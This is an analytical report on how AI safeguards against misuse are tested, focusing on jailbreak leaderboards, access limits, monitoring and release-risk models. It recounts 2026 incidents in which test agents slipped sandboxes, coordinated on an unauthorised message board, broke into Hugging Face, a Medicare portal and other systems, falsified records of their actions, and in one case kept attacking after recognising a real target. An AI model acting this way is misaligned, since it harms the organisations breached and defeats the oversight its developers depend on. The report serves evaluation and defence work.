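The UK institute let experts adapt their attacks to each model, so differences in time may partly reflect who did the testing and what they tried. FAR.AI removed much of this variation for its AI Security Leaderboard by running the same attacks against every model.

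Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. The researchers then generated 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

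Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have been very expensive, so the researchers eliminated weak attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. The remaining attacks then had to work on at least half of 24 further requests. An attack that passed both stages counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of the full set for that domain.

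In July 2026, none of the 1,500 attacks met this standard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's attacks met it in at least one domain. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's did. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok and almost half worked on Gemini, although the expert had not tailored them to either model.

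Timm and colleagues based their estimates of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini on the random attacks. For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the minimum was about $14,200. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a difference of more than a hundredfold between the least and most robust systems. That holds for Grok, but the difference for Gemini is about fiftyfold.

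The minimum cost is what an attacker would probably have to spend if they searched only at random, and only through this collection of techniques. The collection allows over 100 million combinations, and when 1,000 random ones all fail, up to about 0.3% of the total, or some 300,000 combinations, could still work. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust models.

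The results for GPT-5.5 show how much this exclusion may matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that model in any domain, whereas the UK institute had found one for cyber requests in six hours. At the top of the institute's ordinary pay range, £145,000 a year, six hours of one tester's time costs under £500 in wages. That figure leaves out computing and the years it takes to acquire the skill, but it suggests that an expert could pay far less than $14,200. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and it tested the model several weeks later, after OpenAI had updated its safeguards. Either or both may explain why its result differed, and neither test can separate their effects.

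FAR.AI probably undercounted successful attacks, which would make models look safer than they were. Three automated graders judged every answer, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 examples. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. These errors are unlikely to have changed the ranking, because the difference between no jailbreaks and several hundred is so large.

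Another reason for caution about the top of the ranking is that FAR.AI had already tested versions of Anthropic's filters before it published the leaderboard. Anthropic may therefore have fixed some weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers knew about, which would make the model look stronger against them than against testers new to the filters. The leaderboard does not provide a way to check this.

A test with a stricter standard had much worse results. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, put 627 requests to 134 models in October. It gave only two a provisional pass. Of the rest, 51 gave useful advice and 81 gave a complete answer.

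However, when a user announced a plan to commit an atrocity, the models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases. A model could therefore fail this test while refusing almost every openly malicious request, whereas FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on most requests in a domain. Tech Against Terrorism is also asking governments to support benchmarks such as its own. Its result is good evidence that nearly all models sometimes give harmful answers, but a poor guide to how hard a particular model's safeguards are to defeat.

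### Why some safeguards are stronger

The UK institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It used data from a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's score on a set of difficult science questions with how often attacks on it succeeded. Differences in science scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

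The contest covered agents and many kinds of harmful request, so the exact figure may not apply to chatbots that refuse questions about weapons. The result still counts against the idea that safeguards will improve on their own as models do. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them, and on which models it protects with its best techniques. Timm and colleagues similarly attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences.

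BioTIER supports this explanation more directly, because it found that developers had changed their safeguards. Google made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse dangerous requests more often without releasing a new model. Over the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse them, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A developer can therefore strengthen or weaken its safeguards between tests, and customers may not notice.

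Which developer does best also depends on the type of threat. By December 2026 Gray Swan was testing newer models for prompt injection, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Prompt injection tries to hijack a model that is working for an honest user, so these figures don't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

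Safeguards within a single model can differ just as much between domains. The UK institute found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. It suggests this is because some monitoring models cover only one category of request, and because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without frustrating honest users. The second reason would help explain why safeguards against hacking are weaker, since security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. Coverage can also be uneven within a category, and the institute's testers sometimes got answers to harmful requests without a jailbreak.

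FAR.AI's results fit this pattern. Its random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, though it found them for Grok and Gemini in all four other domains. But the automated graders also made the most mistakes in biology, missing a third of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% standard. The misses were probably uneven, because the expert's attacks reached the standard for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the random search's failure to find a universal jailbreak for biology is weaker evidence than it appears. The institute's finding that biology is better defended is more convincing because it comes from experts who attacked the models directly.

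Whether a safeguard holds depends most on the attacker's skill and persistence. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped every fixed attack that FAR.AI tried, which should deter someone who copies techniques from the internet and gives up after a few failures. But skilled testers who adapt their attacks have defeated even the best-defended systems, often in hours or days. Nobody has shown that a current safeguard can stop them indefinitely.

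The UK institute nevertheless argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are worth having, because they delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous abilities and give governments and companies time to prepare. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and the best open-weight model it tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology requests. If that estimate is right, safeguards on closed models may provide only a few months of delay before someone can get similar help from a model with much weaker protection.

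## Access limits and monitoring in real use

Skilled testers can defeat even the best filters, so developers also restrict access and monitor for people who get past the filters. Red teams have trouble testing these controls because they cannot easily find out whether a trusted customer will share its access or an engineer on night duty will dismiss an alarm. Most of the evidence comes from what happened to real systems in 2026.

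### Deciding who gets the model

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. The developer can control more finely what each user can do by checking identities and giving vetted users less restricted versions. These controls all depend on keeping the model hosted and withholding its weights, the trained parameters.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Mozilla's chief technology officer said the model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the latest version of the Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. A criminal with that list could attack Firefox users before Mozilla fixed the flaws. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to selected companies, through its Project Glasswing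 programme, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted only part of the model. Ordinary customers could use Astra, but OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions. People without access to Mythos Preview, by comparison, cannot send it any requests. OpenAI's approach is easier on the public, who can use the rest of the model, but it relies on filters and refusal training to recognise advanced hacking requests. The UK AI Security Institute had broken those safeguards on two earlier OpenAI models.

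### Leaks through partners and accounts

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders was regularly using Mythos Preview. According to TechRadar, the group had help from someone Anthropic had allowed to use its models for evaluation work on another company's behalf. The group had previously accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier, and said it had no evidence that the access went further. The company's wording suggests that its monitoring had not caught the group, though it did not say so.

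When a developer gives more honest defenders access to a restricted model, it also makes a leak more likely, because access can leak through any of them. If each defender independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten defenders and about 40% with 50.

The limit still has some value after a leak. The group reportedly wanted only to test the model, and a few enthusiasts are far less dangerous than a public release would be. But the limit is mainly meant to keep the model away from a small number of capable attackers, and one leak to the wrong people could cause most of the harm it is meant to prevent.

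Accounts on public services are easier to get. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* describes an espionage campaign that used Claude, with human operators stepping in only occasionally. Investigators attributed it to a state-backed group in China. Any checks Anthropic made when the group opened its accounts did not keep it out. Blocking a whole country has a similar weakness, because the block depends on where users appear to be. It is probably less effective against a government agency that can obtain accounts elsewhere than against casual users.

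These cases show that access limits can fail, but not how much misuse they prevent. To measure that, someone would have to count harmful uses the same way before and after a developer restricted a function, and check whether users had moved to another service. Outsiders can attempt this when the results are public, as with images people post on a social network, but for private conversations they would need the developer's records.

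An advantage of hosted models is that access can be withdrawn after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order in June 2026 shut down versions of Mythos other than the preview. Some early testers kept access to the preview, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off. The order shows that a public body with a defensive job can lose access for reasons unrelated to how it used the model.

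### What the limits cost honest users

Safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware and used it to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 events.

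OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, which should help in a future attack but came too late for this one. Vetting works best for people who know in advance that they will need it, because a company under attack cannot wait for a developer to check its credentials. Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to run a large model itself, but a small hospital or local council might have had to respond without one. Safeguard tests that count such refusals as correct do not measure this harm to defenders.

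### What remains once the weights are public

Hugging Face could use GLM 5.2 for this work because nobody at Z.ai had to approve the request. A criminal who downloads the model has the same freedom, because Z.ai has no account or logs for that user. Input and output filters are separate programs, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

When the UK institute finds a jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better-protected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. A staged release helps little after the last stage, because the developer cannot return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

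A model that never learned dangerous material is still harder to misuse after someone downloads it. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and a hacker still has to get past the target's security. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can require accounts, add filters and monitor use. These controls stop people who find it too difficult or expensive to run the model themselves, and these people are probably not the most dangerous users.

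Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on other models can achieve. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If that holds for hacking, companies in a programme like Glasswing would have roughly four months to repair their software before attackers could download a comparable model. That would help a company that repairs flaws in days, but not one that updates its systems once a year.

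### Detection, delay and response

Monitoring can fail because the monitor misses harmful activity, detects it too late, or alerts staff who then make the wrong decision. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful episodes, half of its warnings arrive in time, and staff act correctly on half of those. If all the episodes are equally serious, monitoring prevents only 22.5% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). A developer that reports only the 90% detection rate leaves out the late warnings and wrong decisions, which account for most of the unprevented harm in this example.

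PYMNTS reports that Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign during routine monitoring and told US officials. The detection worked but came late, because several attempts had already partly infiltrated their targets. Anthropic described the volume and speed of the requests as "physically impossible" for a team led by humans, which presumably made the campaign easier to notice. A slower attacker would be less conspicuous.

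Developers publish cases like this in threat reports, which describe the misuse they found and the accounts they banned. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen and that monitors sometimes catch them, but a poor guide to how much misuse goes undetected. If a company bans 500 accounts in one quarter and 1,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, the monitor may have improved, or staff may have started banning people on weaker evidence.

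A developer could estimate how many malicious accounts it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose its monitor finds 80 malicious accounts, outside tips identify 50, and 40 accounts appear on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the 50 accounts in the tips, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all malicious accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 90 accounts, so about ten remain undiscovered.

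This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both mostly catch careless people, the estimate will be too low, because careful attackers appear on neither list. Outsiders would still learn more from the estimate than from a count of bans.

The incidents of 2026 allow a rougher version of the same check, because either the developer or the affected organisation could have noticed them. Monitoring should be most likely to work in these cases, since they involved AI agents that developers were training or testing, and the developer had complete control over the environment and no customer's privacy to protect.

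| Incident | First unauthorised access | Who noticed first | Developer learned of it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, by reviewing old runs | 24 July | 27 July |

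### Hugging Face: alarms that did not stop the tests

OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The two main controls left were a sandbox, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and security monitoring, which was supposed to catch anything unusual on the research network.

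Access limits and monitoring both failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence of warnings:

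- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed after agents had overloaded an internal service. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, removed the agents' credentials and added protections, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
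- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

A monitoring tool warned OpenAI two weeks before the break-in, and staff investigated and correctly identified the source, so detection was not the main failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They seem to have treated each alert as a separate technical problem.

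OpenAI also did poorly at detecting the attack on Hugging Face once it began. None of the alerts it describes came from that attack. The 19 July alert was about what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, and it came six days after the attack had ended. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating that alert.

Hugging Face did much better than OpenAI. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered its main systems, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of its report. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face's own AI was integral to detecting the breach. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The comparison is a little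 unfair to OpenAI, which had tens of thousands of agents to watch, although it had chosen to run that many.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it gives customers would have made a large difference. It reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that come with Codex, its coding agent, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

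These experiments are the right kind of evidence because they compare similar models with and without a control. However, OpenAI calls them preliminary, ran them itself, and designed them after it knew what the agents had done. The same caveats apply to its claim that its new monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if the claim is correct, such an alert might not have prevented the break-in, since the alert on 27 June, two weeks before it, did not.

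The change to OpenAI's response procedure may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued by default unless somebody made a case for stopping it. How well the new procedure works will depend on how often alarms are false, since people who have to stop important work every week because of false alarms will look for ways around it.

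OpenAI's findings also suggest that a developer with limited staff could start by watching long runs on tasks that no model has solved. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

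Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR sent two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI decided which dates they would cover and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. So the account of how the alerts were handled, which matters most for judging the monitoring, comes only from OpenAI. The researchers also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and these were often unreliable.

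METR found that agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR read, but neither report establishes whether they do. This matters for monitoring in general because a monitor that relies on logs an agent can alter is much weaker than its test results suggest.

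### The Medicare portal: nobody noticed

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

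Neither side noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began that review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI might not have found this incident otherwise.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

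The Australian side also lost time, because OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. A developer can shorten its own delays but cannot make overworked staff read its email sooner, which is a good reason to agree on contacts before an incident.

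Finding old incidents is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. Few organisations could afford such a search, so it cannot realistically replace catching problems when they happen.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now warns hacking victims sooner. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare warning had taken 83 days. However, a single case reported by the company itself is weak evidence, and the agent in New South Wales still got in.

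### Anthropic's three organisations: found by looking

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April.

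Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It could have found the earliest ones months sooner if it had looked. The company acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly, would have helped.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding any of them. A useful monitor has to cover nearly all the runs, so in practice most of the reading has to be automated.

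Anthropic ran the tests without its usual filters and misuse monitoring, but the models still had their safety training, which stopped only one of the three. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases, but they show that a developer cannot rely on a model's own judgement as the final safeguard.

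The victims' monitoring did no better. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The only control that worked quickly was a public software registry's automatic security checks. In one incident, the model published harmful software on the registry, and the checks removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems.

These reviews were possible because the developers had kept the records. Some business customers ask developers to store none of their exchanges. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, introduced by Anthropic in September, that automatically monitors for misuse under such an arrangement. The system may catch misuse that it can already detect. But both companies found most of their incidents by searching past exchanges again after learning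 about a new kind of attack, which is impossible if the exchanges were not stored.

### Why incident counts are a biased measure

The number of incidents recorded each year is an unreliable measure of safety controls because it depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first review found three incidents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth in September. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four further categories of unintended behaviour, some of it on websites run by US government agencies. The company considered these cases much less serious. The total grew over the summer and autumn partly because Anthropic was searching more widely, so the increase is weak evidence that its models were becoming more dangerous.

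Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, far more than Anthropic has reported breaching. OpenAI's agents may well have caused more trouble, but the two companies also ran different numbers of tests, may have searched them in different ways, and may disagree about what is serious enough to report. A low count can also mean that a company did not look for incidents.

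Companies also do not always report what they know. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site, and concluded that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the problem and stopped it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode only in September, after a press report, and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

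Even honest reports can leave out details that outsiders need to verify them. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October cases, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, nobody else can check the account with the people affected.

Public databases have the same gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on press coverage. Its entry on Anthropic's tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and covers all three organisations together. It carries the date of Anthropic's announcement, although the earliest break-in happened in April. A monthly count of incidents based on such entries would partly reflect when companies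 chose to announce them.

Successes are rarely recorded, because there is usually nothing to report when a sandbox holds or a filter stops an attack. A control that stops 999 attacks and misses one may therefore enter the public record as a single failure. These unrecorded successes make controls look worse than they are, which at least partly offsets the effect of missed incidents. Since nobody knows the size of either error, the public record can't establish whether controls work better or worse than it suggests.

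According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A log would be most useful if it also recorded how many runs the company searched, how it searched them, and how many attempts its controls stopped. "Six harmful runs out of 141,006" is more informative than "three incidents" because another company could run the same search on its own tests and compare the rates.

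## From test results to a release decision

The UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but OpenAI could not use that figure alone to decide whether to release the model. That much extra work might put off someone who wants a quick way to cause trouble, but it would barely slow someone who had planned to spend months on an attack. The decision also depends on how many people of each kind there are and how much damage they could do.

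There is no agreed method for deciding from test results whether to release a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, government officials feared that users would get around its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the officials improvised a response and raised their concerns informally.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers write such arguments to explain their decisions about developing or deploying a model. A year later, Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for safeguards against misuse with help from the UK institute (AISI), building on the institute's five steps. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that if developers can set thresholds on a measure of how well safeguards work,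 they can make release decisions whose reasoning others can follow.

The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper doesn't show that any real model is safe. The paper assumes that the model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer starts by choosing one route to harm and one kind of attacker. Clymer and colleagues choose someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Specialists then write harmful requests that such a person would need answered, covering each stage of the work in realistic proportions. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them.

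A red team tries to get the answers from the protected model. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Testers can attempt the requests in any order, including the easiest first. This gives them an advantage over a real attacker, who needs particular information at a particular time.

Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour of work. For example, a tester might fulfil 2 requests in the first 20 hours, find a universal jailbreak, and fulfil 50 more in the next 5 hours. Recording only the time to the first success would not show this jump.

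The developer tests account bans separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to open a new account to their recorded time. If it actually banned them, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If a tester works for 30 hours and would have received four bans, and each new account takes 5 hours, the developer records 50 hours.

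The test must also adjust the timing of repairs. In the example, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next repair, but experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. So during the test, the developer retrains the models after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

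The developer then combines the testers' curves, extends the trend, and uses it to estimate harm. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different points.

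The developer calculates *R* without the assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This seems to be a slip, because the added harm could then never be positive.)

Red-team results enter through another equation:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

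Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number the attacker would make per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day and has a 0.5% chance of success after 60 days with the unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards for those 180 requests takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 100 days to reach the same 0.5% chance.

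In this model, safeguards only delay attackers. They lower the risk to the extent that attackers give up rather than spend the extra time, so the same 40-day delay could stop most impatient attackers but almost no determined ones.

### A decision that turns on 0.05 percentage points

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of harm. The table uses invented success rates to show how much harm a release would add. The last two rows show two estimates for the same protected assistant.

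| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time between successes | Expected harm per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 10 years | $100 million | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.5% | 2 years | $500 million | $400 million |
| Protected assistant, lower estimate | 0.15% | Nearly 7 years | $150 million | $50 million |
| Protected assistant, higher estimate | 0.2% | 5 years | $200 million | $100 million |

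If the developer allows a release to add at most $75 million a year, it can release the assistant under the lower estimate but not the higher one. That limit corresponds to 0.175%, halfway between the two estimates, which are 0.05 percentage points apart.

Nobody can measure a success rate that precisely. A trial would need about 50,000 full attempts to reliably distinguish 0.15% from 0.2%, and each attempt would last at least two weeks. Waiting for real attacks wouldn't help either, because at 100 attempts a year, 50,000 would take about 500 years.

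The calculation is more useful for judging how much the safeguards help. On the lower estimate, they prevent $350 million of the $400 million in harm that the unprotected assistant would add, or about 88%. On the higher estimate, they prevent 75%. These percentages are the same whether there are 10 attempts or 1,000, provided the safeguards don't affect the number of attempts. A developer can therefore say with some confidence that its safeguards prevent most of the added harm, while having little idea whether the remaining harm is above or below $75 million.

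Someone also has to choose the $75 million threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and all scored below 25%. A company that defines its threshold only with a word such as "severe" can complete the calculation but has no number to compare the result with.

Several of the companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company counts its rivals' models as part of the existing risk, ten releases could each add $50 million in risk and pass a $75 million limit, although together they would add $500 million.

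### Where the estimate could be wrong

The case depends on red-teamers being at least as good at getting past safeguards as the people they stand in for. This is plausible when those people are novices, especially if the testers are specialists who earn large bonuses for success. Clymer and colleagues also say that testers should hold no shares in the developer, since a tester with shares could lose money by finding a problem that delays a release.

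The assumption is much weaker for other attackers. A developer has to claim in its case that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. That claim would not cover the state-backed group that used Claude for espionage, so the developer would need a separate case for it. Because novices can also copy experts' jailbreaks, the paper allows testers to search for published jailbreaks and buy others on black markets, but testers will not find a jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself.

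The model also counts only the attacker's time. It assumes that people make the same requests they would make to an unprotected assistant, in the same order, and put up with the delays. Someone might instead give up on the assistant after a week of refusals and go back to textbooks. If the delay is long enough, the equation can give people with the protected assistant a lower chance of success than people with no assistant, which makes little sense because those with the assistant can stop using it.

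Expert estimates are a bigger problem, because there is hardly any data on how often people attempt such attacks or how much harm a success would cause. In the invented example, suppose experts agree only that there are between 50 and 200 attempts a year and that each success would cause between $500 million and $2 billion of harm. Even if everyone accepts the 0.15% success rate, the release could add from $12.5 million to $200 million of expected harm a year.

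Much of the paper's argument depends on such estimates. It lists only expert assessment as evidence that the requests are representative, that the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious, and that the simulations of a sudden failure are cautious. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

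A developer can choose pessimistic numbers when it is uncertain, but the overestimates multiply. If it doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the harm per success and the added chance of success, the estimated harm rises eightfold, from $50 million to $400 million. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

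Conditions can also change after release. The developer in the example keeps its red team working and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to turn better answers into a successful attack.

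That result depends on the kind of harm. A developer has time to react to an attacker who needs months to make a weapon, but a hacker may need only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats for future work. Their approach therefore suits safeguards against biological misuse better than the cyber safeguards that the UK institute broke in six hours.

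The model also uses a fixed number of attempts per year. If news of a capable assistant raised the number from 100 to 130, expected harm at a 0.15% success rate would be $195 million. The release would then add $95 million and exceed the limit, even though the safeguards worked as well as before.

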